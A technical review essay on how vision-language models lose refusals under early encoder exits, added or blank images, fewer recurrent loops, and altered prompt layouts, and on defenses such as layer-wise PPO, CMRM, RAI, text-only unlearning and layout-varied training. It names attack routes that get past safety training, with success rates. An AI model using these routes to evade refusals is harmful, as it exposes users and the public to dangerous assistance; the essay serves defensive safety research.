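L-PPO only slightly worsened the model's answers to ordinary questions. Averaged over all exits, accuracy on VQA-v2 fell from 48.73% to 48.23%, with the largest loss, 0.8 points, at late exits. A separate reward model also scored the answers to these questions slightly lower, at −2.50 compared with −2.31 before training. The model refused 4.0% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 4.7%. Most of this drop came from early exits. At late exits the rate rose from 2.9% to 3.2%, which is less than one extra refusal per layer in a test of 150 questions. So L-PPO did not lower the ASR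 by making the model refuse everything.

### What the trained model writes

Bachu and colleagues sort the changes into strong improvement, partial improvement and no improvement. At exit 22, the model answered a request for advice on harassing women before training and properly refused it afterwards. When asked at exit 15 to design a website for making a gun, it discussed the target audience before training, but afterwards replied only that making a gun in the city was possible. At exit 17, it still listed steps for a drug pipe after training, though the text was more repetitive and less useful.

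On the custom prompts, Llama Guard's figure after training (37.96%) is more than twice the volunteers' (16.74%), probably because Llama Guard tends to label replies like the one about the gun unsafe. If so, the share of answers with usable harmful content is closer to the volunteers' figure.

Some replies don't fit the three categories well. At exit 9, the trained model answered the bomb request with "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you're asking", and at exit 13 it gave nearly the same answer to a question about tax evasion. Neither reply is harmful, but neither shows that the model recognized the request as dangerous, and a user who rephrased the request might get a different answer. For exit 15, Bachu and colleagues print two answers to the bomb request paired with the same city skyline image, both from the model after L-PPO. One is a plain refusal and the other is this vague apology. Random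 sampling or separate training runs could explain the difference.

### Supervised fine-tuning and a missing comparison

Supervised fine-tuning on RedTeam-2K lowered the average ASR on the custom prompts from 64.62% to 55.14%, compared with 37.96% for L-PPO. The gap was smallest at early exits, where fine-tuning reached 51.22% and L-PPO 45.15%, so the simpler method achieved four fifths of L-PPO's reduction. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR only from 70.00% to 69.00% at middle exits and from 48.50% to 45.21% at late exits, where L-PPO reached 21.25%.

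Bachu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning overfits because its loss compares answers token by token, and that a fine-tuned model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has begun one. They tested neither explanation, but the second is plausible. A model that has only seen refusals that start at the first word has not been trained to stop partway through a harmful answer, while PPO lowers the probability of harmful answers whenever the model produces them.

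The paper also doesn't specify which layer's embeddings the fine-tuned model received. If it was the default layer, the comparison changes both the algorithm and the layer, and either might have caused the poor results at middle exits.

A more useful baseline would be ordinary PPO with the same data and reward model but the default embedding, tested at each early exit. This would isolate the effect of training on an intermediate layer's embedding, but Bachu and colleagues do not report it. They say LLaVA-1.5 had safety training only in its language backbone, so any reinforcement learning on harmful requests paired with images might raise refusals at every exit. The results show that training with L-PPO makes the model safer at early exits, but not how much of the gain depends on using the intermediate layer.

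### The theoretical guarantee

Bachu and colleagues also make a mathematical claim, that L-PPO "ensures a reduction" in ICET vulnerability at the chosen layer. It rests on a theorem from Schulman and colleagues' 2015 work on trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of model π, and let L(π′) be an estimate of the updated model's reward, based on answers from the old one. Then

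J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4A_max γρ² / (1 − γ)²

where A_max is the size of the largest advantage and ρ is the largest change in the model's output probabilities in any situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no update, ρ is zero and the two sides are equal. Any update that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise the expected reward.

The theorem doesn't depend on where the inputs come from, so it applies to layer-l embeddings but contains no information about image encoders. The guarantee holds only if the update raises the right-hand side with the penalty included, and PPO never calculates that penalty.

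Clipping is meant to keep updates small, but it doesn't strictly limit how far q can move. Once a token's q leaves the range in the favoured direction, that token's loss has zero gradient, so it neither moves q further out nor moves it back. Updates for other tokens still change the same adapter weights, and over 20 to 30 passes on each mini-batch they can move q further out of range.

Perfect clipping would not help much either. If every token's probability stayed within 20% of its old value, ρ could still be as large as 0.1. With illustrative values of γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, the penalty would then be 4 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 396, while the average rewards in these experiments lie between −0.83 and 0.90. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would require ρ to be below 0.0016.

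Bachu and colleagues define an action as the whole answer rather than a single token. With one action per request there are no later steps, so γ drops out and the penalty disappears. But L(π′) then equals J(π′), and the theorem reduces to the statement that the expected reward rises if the expected reward rises, which is true by definition. If each token were an action instead, the penalty would make the guarantee far too loose to use.

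The guarantee also concerns reward, not harm. On the custom prompts, reward rose by 0.05 at early exits while ASR fell by 30 points, and reward rose by 0.80 at middle exits while ASR fell by only 22.5 points. The two measures are related, but a guarantee about reward does not extend to ASR.

Finally, J is an average over one layer's inputs. Training at layer 9 changes weights that the backbone uses for every image embedding, and the theorem does not bound how this affects answers to embeddings from layer 17 or the default layer.

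### One adapter or twenty-four

Bachu and colleagues describe L-PPO as working "on a per-layer basis", using the embeddings of one particular layer. This seems to mean that they trained a separate adapter for each exit and tested it at the same exit, but they never give the number of adapters. Their summary for general readers, published with the ICML abstract, instead describes a model that learns from "multiple layers" and can then refuse at different stages of processing, which sounds like a single model.

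If each exit had its own adapter, the average ASR of 37.96% is taken over as many as 24 different models, and no single model has been shown to be that safe across its exits. Separate adapters would still suit a company that knows in advance where its product will exit. They take little storage, since an adapter on two square matrices in each of the backbone's 32 layers would have about 4.2 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the backbone's total. But they offer much less protection when someone outside the company downloads the model and exits at a layer the developer did not expect, or leaves the adapter out.

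No one has reported training an adapter at one layer and testing it with an exit at another. Testing every combination of training layer and exit layer would answer most questions about whether the training transfers, and even a few combinations would help. Chen and colleagues found that the encoder's layers fall into groups with similar vectors, so an adapter trained at layer 18 may well work at layer 17 too. It is harder to guess whether an adapter for layer 9 leaves refusals at layer 23 intact.

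Bachu and colleagues leave unified training, on all encoder layers at once, to future work. They argue that each layer learns distinct representations, so unified training could weaken the "fine-grained safety guarantees" of L-PPO and might reduce the model's general usefulness. They suggest transferring knowledge between layers or adding safety constraints that apply to all of them. Their concern about usefulness is reasonable but untested, and their concern about guarantees is weaker because the theorem guarantees little.

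### Public accounts of the work

The university's article claims much more than these results support. Bernstein reports that after retraining, the model "reliably refused to answer dangerous queries". TechRadar's *Researchers find a way to address the problem of AI forgetting how...* changes this to "consistently refused". According to Llama Guard, the trained model still gave harmful answers to 38% of the custom prompts and 42% of the AdvBench requests, or 68% of the AdvBench requests at early exits. The volunteers' figures are lower, but a model that gives a harmful answer to one request in six does not refuse reliably.

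The L-PPO tests removed layers only from LLaVA-1.5's image encoder and left the backbone intact. The encoder's 24 layers have about 300 million weights, roughly 4% of the model's total, so an exit at layer 16 removes about 1% of the model and even an exit at layer 1 leaves about 96%. The tests therefore don't support Bernstein's statement that the model also refused when it ran "with only a fraction of its original architecture". Nor do they support the article's explanation that retraining changes how the model understands risky content, because they measured answers and did not examine the model's internal activations.

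Bernstein is more accurate about the long-term aim. The article describes safety across every internal layer as the researchers' "ultimate goal", which implies that they had not reached it.

### Training at many depths at once

No one appears to have published a method that trains a VLM's refusals across many image-encoder exits at once. The nearest work is on text-only models. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) studies language models that apply the same block of weights several times in a row. Whoever runs such a model chooses the number of repetitions, or loops, and fewer loops take less compute. Like early exit, changing the number of loops changes how the model runs without changing its weights.

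Running fewer loops also weakens refusals. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking normally runs four loops. With two, it kept 89% of its accuracy on school maths problems, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. After a single loop, a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the model's activations, but the refusal direction had not settled. In three Ouro models, the direction after one loop had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 to 0.84 with the one at full depth.

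Azizi and colleagues reasoned that standard safety training only requires this direction to exist at the last loop, so training at every depth should make it exist at every depth. They trained low-rank adapters for the related model Ouro-1.4B on identical refusal data in three ways. One applied the loss at the final loop, one at a weighted mixture of all the loops, and one at a loop chosen at random for each example. These are the results:

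| Training | Harmful requests helped, one loop (%) | Harmless requests refused, one loop (%) | Refusal gap, one loop | Refusal gap, four loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 73.7 |
| Final loop | 0.9 | 86.5 | 11.8 | 74.1 |
| Weighted mixture | 0.9 | 92.6 | 6.6 | 73.7 |
| Random loop | 0.8 | 58.5 | 39.9 | 79.7 |

The refusal gap is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points. All figures exclude answers that failed a check for repetitive, broken text.

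The three methods look the same if we count only harmful answers. Training only at the final loop stopped the one-loop model from helping with nearly all harmful requests, but it did so by making the model refuse almost everything. Random-loop training produced a larger gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. This advantage held when Azizi and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, with an average gap of 43 points compared with 7 for final-loop training.

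In Ouro-1.4B, training at the default depth produced the whole fall in harmful answers at one loop. The L-PPO experiments lack the baseline needed to rule out a similar effect, so their fall in ASR at early exits may not come from training on the intermediate layer. The over-refusal test is some evidence in L-PPO's favour, since LLaVA-1.5 did not start refusing harmless questions. A second text-only model, Huginn-0125, gave a different result from Ouro. It normally runs 32 loops, and training at the final loop left harmful help at 19.4% when it ran only four. Random-depth training kept harmful help at or below 4.0% at every depth.

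There is little evidence that unified training reduces usefulness at full depth. Ouro-1.4B solved 78.3% of the maths problems at four loops both before and after random-loop training. At one loop, random-loop training lowered its accuracy from 43.3% to 30.0%, but final-loop training lowered it almost as much, to 31.7%. Random-loop training is a large improvement at one loop, but the model still refused more than half of all harmless requests, so that setting isn't usable.

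An early exit from LLaVA-1.5's image encoder leaves the backbone complete, whereas running fewer loops shortens the computation that produces the refusal. The effect of depth on refusal also varies among text-only models. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B, a model without loops, it kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its maths accuracy. Still, the training method would carry over easily. L-PPO could draw a new exit layer for each training example and change nothing else, using about as much computation as one run at one layer. Comparing that with PPO at the default layer would test whether training on several layers helps and whether it takes too much computation.

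*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) also works with text alone. It freezes all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trains a small router that decides, for each token and layer, whether to run the layer or replace it with an adapter that needs less computation. After the router has learned to save computation, Li and Harris look for its unsafe answers and change its decisions, first for a whole layer and then for single tokens, until the same request gets a safe answer. They then train the router on the changes that worked. On harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the full model gave unsafe answers 8.33% of the time, SafeDepth 30.21%, the earlier layer-skipping method FlexiDepth 41.67%, and DiffSkip, another earlier method, 31.25%. The safety training therefore gained little over DiffSkip on this benchmark. It did better on a set of human-written jailbreaks, where unsafe answers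 fell from FlexiDepth's 55.44% to 25.25%, and refusals of harmless requests on XSTest fell from 12% to 4%.

SafeDepth finds shortcuts that preserve existing refusals, which helps a developer who controls the router. It doesn't protect a model whose user picks the layers, because it doesn't make the refusals themselves more robust.

VLM developers already train early exits for accuracy. *FREE* (2025) adds a small layer at each exit of BLIP-2 and trains it to imitate the final layer's output. In an image encoder, a similar layer could turn layer-16 vectors into close approximations of the vectors the projector was trained on, so the backbone would need no new refusal training. Its effect on refusals would depend on how accurate those approximations were for images paired with harmful requests.

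## Changing how images reach the language model

A backbone can lose refusals even when the image vectors come from the encoder's normal layer, rather than from an unusual one as in early exit. Giving images to a chat model that learned to refuse in text is enough to cause this. Developers also combine several encoder layers or change where the image sits in the prompt. In all three cases, the backbone receives input that its refusal training may not have covered. Researchers have tested remedies for added images and rearranged prompts, but work on combined layers has focused on accuracy.

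### Adding images to a model that refuses in text

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang et al., ACL 2025) measured how much an image weakens refusals in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V. All three models join a CLIP encoder to a version of Vicuna.

Their main test set, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 harmful requests with harmless pictures. Each request makes sense without its picture, so the researchers could remove or replace the picture without changing the request. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the answers and in effect counted anything other than a refusal as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of answers judged unsafe.

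| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 |
| Request and written caption | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
| Request and picture | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 |
| Request and blank image | 56.87 | 38.51 | 52.36 |
| Request and picture with added noise | 57.21 | 32.88 | 55.29 |

A blank image weakened refusals almost as much as the real picture in the two smaller models, and more in the 13B model, so the picture's content explains little of the effect. Every row used the same backbone weights, so the backbone could still refuse but did so much less often once the prompt included image vectors.

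The size of the effect depends on the requests. On a second set of 330 jailbreak prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.73% of the prompts alone and 21.52% when they were paired with everyday photographs. The effect probably also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image made some VLMs stricter, and the three models here are closely related.

### Moving the activations back

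Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to a shift in the backbone's activations. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and plotted it in two dimensions. Prompts with an image, even a blank one, formed a separate cluster from text-only prompts. In their account, the backbone learned to refuse prompts whose activations fall in the text-only region, and adding an image moves the activation out of that region.

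The plot alone is weak evidence, because a model that refused perfectly would probably also represent whether an image was present. Their correction, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), is a better test because it moves the activations and checks whether refusals return. It needs three activations for the same request: h_image with the real picture, h_text with no picture, and h_blank with an image that carries no information. The difference between h_text and h_blank estimates what the mere presence of an image does, and CMRM reverses it:

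h′ = h_image + α(h_text − h_blank)

With α = 1, the right-hand side equals h_text + (h_image − h_blank). This is the activation for the request alone, plus whatever the real picture adds to a blank one. Suppose, for illustration, that a higher number on some scale means a stronger tendency to refuse, and that the request scores 5 alone, 2 with a blank image and 2.5 with the real picture. The corrected value is 2.5 + 5 − 2 = 5.5. (A later formula in the paper subtracts the difference instead of adding it. That would push the activation further from the text-only region, so it is probably a slip.)

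CMRM makes this change at the last token in every layer of the backbone, without altering the weights. One version computes the difference for each request, which requires running the model on two extra inputs. Another version needs less computation because it extracts a single direction from a set of examples and uses it for every request.

With the real pictures, the per-request version lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, close to the 1.91% for text alone. The single direction lowered it to 5.41%. For the 13B model, the rate was 0.79% with the per-request version and 4.95% with the single direction. A direction taken only from VLSafe also lowered the 7B model's unsafe rate on the jailbreak prompts from 21.52% to 6.06%, so the method does not depend on having examples of the same kind of request.

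The correction worked best when applied to the whole backbone. In one comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 4.32% of answers were unsafe after changing all 32 layers, compared with 16.94% after changing only layers 5 to 24. The per-request version reduced accuracy only slightly on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 68.03% to 66.14% for the 7B model and from 73.10% to 72.65% for the 13B model. These are ordinary questions, though, so the scores provide little evidence about whether the corrected model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

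These results support the idea that the shift is a cause of the lost refusals, at least in this family of models. But VLSafe is an easy case for the method because its pictures are irrelevant to the requests, so returning the model to its text-only behaviour loses nothing. If someone asks an innocent-sounding question about a dangerous picture, h_text is the activation for an innocent question, and a refusal has to come entirely from the difference between h_image and h_blank.

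CMRM might also reduce ICET. If h_blank came from the same early exit as h_image, the correction would remove both the average effect of the unfamiliar layer and the effect of having an image.

### Pictures that carry the danger themselves

In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that put harmful content in the image, for instance as written text. They used the vectors in Qwen2-VL's backbone for words such as "violence" and "illegal" to mark an "unsafe" region, then measured the cosine similarity between those vectors and the image vectors at each layer.

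Image vectors were less similar to the unsafe words in successful attacks than in attacks the model refused. Wang and colleagues conclude that the projector places dangerous image content too far from the unsafe region for the backbone to recognize it. The pattern across layers only partly fits this explanation, because the gap was small in the early layers and grew with depth, while a misplacement by the projector should appear from the first layer. The backbone's own processing may be losing the signal.

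Their remedy, Risk Awareness Injection (RAI), adds the missing signal before the first backbone layer. For an image vector h and unsafe word vectors uₖ with cosine similarities sₖ,

h′ = h + Σ sₖ uₖ / |uₖ|

where the sum includes only words whose similarity exceeds a threshold. An image vector with a similarity of 0.08 to "fraud", for example, would move 0.08 units in the direction of that word. Changing 0.5% to 1% of the image vectors was enough, and changing more reduced the model's ability to read pictures. There is no training.

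Wang and colleagues report that RAI lowered the average attack success rate against LLaVA-1.6-7B on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful image-and-text requests, from 49.42% to 3.62%. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of visual reasoning, hardly changed (42.9 before and 42.8 after).

The safety results need to be replicated before they can be relied on heavily. On MM-SafetyBench, the figures for ShiftDC, a rival method, are almost exactly 30% of the unprotected model's in every category and for all three models. For DeepSeek-VL, the RAI figures are 15.3% of the unprotected model's in all 18 combinations of risk category and image type. Separate measurements seem unlikely to produce such constant ratios.

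With RAI, the reported ASR for LLaVA-1.6 on one group of jailbreak prompts with blank images fell from 82% to 6.63%. A blank image contains no danger for RAI to amplify. If the drop is real, the method must work at least partly in some other way, perhaps by adding the equivalent of a few alarming words to the prompt.

### Training on text alone

CMRM and RAI correct a model while it runs, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. A change to the weights is harder to remove, and text-only training data are much easier to collect than data with images. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) had already tested whether text-only training carries over to images. The work later appeared in Findings of EMNLP 2024 as *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, but the figures here come from the preprint.

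Unlearning means training a model away from outputs it would otherwise produce. Chakraborty and colleagues minimized

loss = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_normal

L_harm is the usual language-model loss on a harmful answer, which is large when the model assigns that answer a low probability. Training pushes L_harm up because it has a minus sign. L_refuse is the same kind of loss on a refusal, and L_normal is the KL divergence between the new and the original model on ordinary questions. If the probability of one harmful token drops from 50% to 5%, its loss rises from 0.69 to 3.00, which lowers the total by 1.15. The harmful-answer term could keep falling without limit, so the other two terms must keep the model coherent.

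The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the ordinary ones from TruthfulQA, both of which contain only text. Training changed adapters in the backbone and left the image encoder and projector fixed. For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues trained other copies of the same model on harmful requests with images. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent, as judged by Llama Guard.

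| Training | New text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces (images) | miniJailbreak-V28K (images) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.22 | 75.69 | 37.50 | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.00 | 7.52 | 1.79 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 11.11 | 28.47 | 21.03 | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep images | 15.11 | 61.11 | 38.22 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning, JailbreakV images | 9.78 | 7.86 | 6.79 | 14.3 |

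Text-only unlearning did better on the two image benchmarks than any of the training that used images, and it took less than a sixth of the time. It also worked on LLaVA-1.6, lowering the attack success rate on Jailbreak in Pieces from 54.86% to 2.08%. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQA-v2 barely changed (68.17% before, 68.54% after), but a reward model scored its answers to new TruthfulQA questions lower, at 0.31 compared with 0.49.

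This doesn't show that images are useless in safety training. FigStep is small and contains only pictures of written text, and fine-tuning on the more varied JailbreakV images almost matched text-only unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces. Chakraborty and colleagues consider the range of harms in the data more important than whether the data include images. The comparison also leaves out ordinary fine-tuning on the text data, so either the unlearning loss or the choice of data could explain the advantage of text-only unlearning.

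These results appear to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose LLaVA model refused requests in text but often failed to refuse the same requests with an image. This is probably because the two studies concern different kinds of text training. A standard refusal depends on the model's state at the end of the prompt, which an image can shift, whereas the L_harm term makes harmful sentences less likely anywhere in an answer. In one reply, the unlearned model starts to discuss making the drug items in a picture, then stops and declines. Chakraborty and colleagues consider this ability to stop partway through an answer the main difference between unlearning and fine-tuning.

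This makes text-only unlearning an obvious baseline for layer-wise PPO. Text-only unlearning uses no image vectors from any layer, so if it lowered the ASR at LLaVA-1.5's early exits, a developer might not need to train on those exits. Chakraborty and colleagues varied only the kind of harmful input and did not test different encoder layers.

### Models that read several encoder layers

In LLaVA-1.5, choosing another layer is a change to a finished model. Other developers train their models from the start on vectors from several layers. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Connector for MLLMs*, tried three ways of doing this with LLaVA-1.5's encoder. (They count the step that cuts the image into patches as layer 1, so their layer 24 is LLaVA-1.5's usual layer 23.)

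The simplest change adds more image vectors. The model keeps all 576 vectors from the usual layer and adds vectors from two earlier layers, averaged in groups of eight. Each earlier layer contributes 72 vectors, so the backbone receives 720. Another version keeps the number at 576 but joins each patch's vectors from three layers end to end. Each joined vector has 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 numbers, and the projector turns it into one vector for the backbone.

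The third version uses every layer up to the usual one. It averages the layers in two groups of twelve and joins both averages to the vector from the usual layer, which again gives 3,072 numbers. This version did best, raising accuracy from 62.0% to 63.8% on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and from 66.8% to 69.5% on ScienceQA.

Yao and colleagues followed LLaVA-1.5's two training stages using the combined vectors, so the backbone was trained on these vectors. They report no test of refusals.

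The Llama models take in image information differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that combines the image encoder's final output with the outputs of layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 31. Each image patch is represented by six vectors of 1,280 numbers, or 7,680 numbers in total. The language model has extra cross-attention layers through which text positions receive information from these vectors, rather than having the vectors placed in its sequence of words. The paper came out before Llama 3.2 Vision, so the released model may differ in some details.

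Qwen3-VL spreads the image over several layers of the backbone. The Qwen Team, in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), adapted a design called DeepStack. The encoder's final output goes through a projector and enters the backbone's sequence in the usual way. Three earlier encoder layers each have a projector of their own, and the model adds the results to the backbone's activations after its first three layers:

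hⱼ ← hⱼ + Pⱼ(eⱼ), for j = 1, 2, 3

Here hⱼ stands for the activations at the image positions after backbone layer j, eⱼ for the vectors from the encoder layer assigned to it, and Pⱼ for that encoder layer's projector. The sequence doesn't get longer. The original DeepStack used the extra entries for high-resolution views of the image, not for earlier encoder layers. The Qwen Team trained the projectors first and then the whole model, including the image encoder, on about two trillion tokens.

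### What "early exit" means in Llama 3.2

In LLaVA-1.5, an exit at layer 16 has a clear meaning because one layer supplies the whole image embedding. If Llama 3.2 Vision uses the six-part design, the same exit is ambiguous. By layer 16, the encoder has produced only the parts from layers 4, 8 and 16, and something still has to replace the parts from layer 24, layer 31 and the final output.

Software could repeat the layer-16 vectors in the empty places or fill them with zeros. It could also put layer 16 in all six places, replacing even the parts that were available. Or it could run the whole encoder and replace only the final output. This would leave 6,400 of the 7,680 numbers per patch unchanged, and the exit would save no computation because layer 31 would still have to run.

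This choice affects how to interpret the finding that most early exits barely affected Llama 3.2's refusals. Bachu and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety training with images. But if an exit changed only one of the six parts, the backbone still had mostly familiar input, and the result would be little evidence of how robust the refusals are. In a version that kept every part already computed, later exits would change less of the input than earlier ones, since an exit at layer 3 leaves none of the six original parts and an exit at layer 25 leaves four. ICET-16 in Llama 3.2 is not necessarily equivalent to ICET-16 in LLaVA-1.5, even though the numbers match.

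The effect of stopping the image encoder early is also unclear for Qwen3-VL. Doing so removes the encoder's final output, which is the main image input to the language model, but may leave some of the three additional inputs intact. How much harm this does depends on which inputs the trained model relies on.

### Which image entry the answer depends on

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* by giving the entries different versions of the same picture. In one test, they recoloured an object from red to blue in each of 64 photographs, gave the blue version to only the main entry or only the later ones, and asked the model what colour the object was.

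Two models with similar designs can rely on different entries. In Qwen3-VL-8B, altering the main entry turned 81 of 124 answers blue, while altering the later entries turned none. In the original DeepStack model, altering the later entries changed 80 of 128 answers, while altering the main entry changed only 6.

Du and colleagues also replaced whole entries with zeros. The table gives accuracy in percent on GQA questions about the attributes of objects.

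| Entries kept | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Original DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.50 | 72.75 | 79.50 |
| Main only | 72.20 | 71.90 | 77.85 |
| Later only | 54.45 | 67.60 | 76.05 |
| None | 31.55 | 43.20 | 11.45 |

Removing the later entries from Qwen3-VL-8B lowered performance by 0.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from no loss. A developer might well remove them to reduce data transfer. In the original DeepStack, sending only the main entry from one machine to another took about half the data, with similar accuracy.

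An entry that seems unimportant can also become influential when the picture gets worse. In a test with striped shapes, Du and colleagues gave the later entries of Qwen3-VL-32B the wrong stripe direction. This changed 20% of answers when the main entry had a clear picture, but 81% when it had a slightly blurred one. When the entries received matching pictures, the model still answered every question correctly at that level of blur. A safety test that uses only clear pictures could therefore miss an effect of the later entries.

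None of the papers on these designs measures refusals while varying the set of encoder layers. Du and colleagues can already change or remove each entry without retraining. Running harmful and harmless requests through the four conditions in the table would show whether an entry that has little effect on accuracy affects refusals.

### Training on varied prompt layouts

A VLM receives its request in a template that marks the user's turn, the model's turn and the position of the image. Refusals weaken when this template differs from the one used in training, even if the encoder layer, the projector and the words of the request stay the same.

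Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, trained models to give the same kind of answer whatever the layout. Let A be a set of layouts and a(x) the request x in layout a. They minimized

loss = Σ_harmful Σ_a L(refusal | a(x)) + Σ_harmless Σ_a L(helpful answer | a(x))

where L is the ordinary language-model loss on the desired answer. The harmful half teaches the model to refuse in every layout. The harmless half matters just as much, because without it a model could lower its loss by treating an odd layout as a reason to refuse.

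The data had 4,994 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless instructions. Shayegani and colleagues used 7,995 of these examples for training and the rest for validation. There were eight layouts, including the standard ones with and without an image, so one pass through every training example in every layout would contain 63,960 prompts. They paired requests with random pictures, some harmful and some harmless, to stop the model from using the picture as a cue. As in L-PPO, they trained only adapters in the backbone.

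They trained Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Phi-3.5-vision for one pass over the data and tested them on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The ASRs below are averages over two automatic judges and seven layouts, excluding the standard text-only prompt. The refusal column shows how often the models refused harmless instructions in the standard layout with an image. All figures are percentages.

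| Model | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, HarmBench | Harmless instructions refused | Accuracy, VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.25 → 0.00 | 31.64 → 0.00 | 8.27 → 4.04 | 81.53 → 81.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.04 → 2.60 | 74.07 → 5.89 | 3.08 → 5.58 | 67.88 → 63.07 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 47.38 → 2.31 | 49.79 → 5.36 | 7.50 → 7.12 | 62.88 → 71.92 |

ASR fell sharply in all three models, and over-refusal can't explain it, since the models still answered more than nine in ten harmless instructions. But those instructions were ordinary, and harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test. LLaVA also lost almost five points of accuracy on questions about pictures, more than the "minimal" decrease that Shayegani and colleagues describe.

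For LLaVA, the training also removed much of the increase in harmful answers caused by adding an image. Before training, in the standard layout, Llama Guard classified 26.73% of LLaVA's answers to AdvBench requests as harmful without an image and 59.04% with one. After training, the figures were 4.23% and 5.19%.

Phi was already fairly safe in the standard layout with an image, and the effect of training there depends on the measure. The rate of unsafe responses measured by Llama Guard rose from 1.35% to 3.46% on AdvBench and from 2% to 6% on HarmBench, but the rate based on counting standard refusal phrases fell on both sets. The changes are small, but training that helps in unusual layouts may not help in the standard one.

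All eight tested layouts also appeared in training. The test requests came from other datasets and the test pictures were new, so the refusals extended to new content. But the results can't show whether the models learned to ignore layout in general, as Shayegani and colleagues intend, or only to refuse in those eight layouts. Training on six layouts and testing on the other two would help distinguish these possibilities. Comparing against a model trained on the same 9,994 examples in only the standard layout would also help, since some of the improvement may come from additional refusal training.

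The same loss would work with encoder exits in place of layouts. Training would leave out some exits for testing and include harmless examples at each exit used, to limit over-refusal.

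## Where refusal is computed: a neuron-level study of ten models

Pruning can remove parts of the backbone itself, unlike an early exit or a new prompt layout, so its effect on refusals depends on which parts produce them. If a few units produce most refusals, losing those units could undo the safety training and leave the rest of the model intact. A small loss should matter less if refusals are the sum of many weak contributions.

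In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for safety neurons in ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. A neuron, in this study, is one of the numbers that a backbone layer computes at each token. Six of the models attach an image encoder to an existing language model. The other four (two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Gemma-4-31B) were released as multimodal from the start.

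### Separating the picture from the question

Many safety tests pair a harmful picture with a harmful question, so a refusal could be a response to either. Li and colleagues built two datasets to separate the two effects. ViSafe-Detect, which they used to find neurons, has 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures. Every picture comes with the same neutral question, asking for the steps of the activity shown, so only the picture can make an example harmful.

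ViSafe-Eval measures the effect of removing neurons. It combines 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, an everyday photograph, a harmful picture and an image of the request's text. The accompanying question is the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question or the neutral question, for a total of about 11,300 prompts per model.

In the unmodified models, refusal depended mostly on the written question. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of the harmful requests whatever the image. When the question was harmless and unrelated to the picture, harmful pictures led to refusals between 3.5% and 41.6% of the time. Everyday photographs often had nearly the same effect (18.4% compared with 18.6% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B), so many of those refusals may be reactions to a question that doesn't fit the picture.

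With the neutral question, the refusal rate for harmful pictures ranged from 10.4% in GLM-4.1V to 93.4% in Qwen3.5-9B. Every model refused more often when requests were written out as images, at rates from 61.7% to 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal follows the text a model can read, including text in the picture. That is right as a tendency, but four models refused about nine in ten harmful pictures even when the question was harmless. The choice of requests also favours text, because ViSafe-Eval includes only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused in plain text.

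### Finding neurons that affect refusal

Li and colleagues first compared neuron activations on harmful requests that a model refused with those on harmless requests that it answered. This reduced about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates. A neuron's activation can differ between the two groups without influencing the answer, so they tested the candidates one at a time. They replaced a neuron's activation on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones, and kept the neuron only if this reduced the likelihood of refusal by clearly more than the same change to randomly chosen neurons did. They then held the confirmed neurons at these averages and repeated the search twice.

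The repeats are there because of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a removed part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw this in a seven-billion-parameter text-only model. When they disabled one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the predicted word, even though the model had been trained without parts being randomly switched off.

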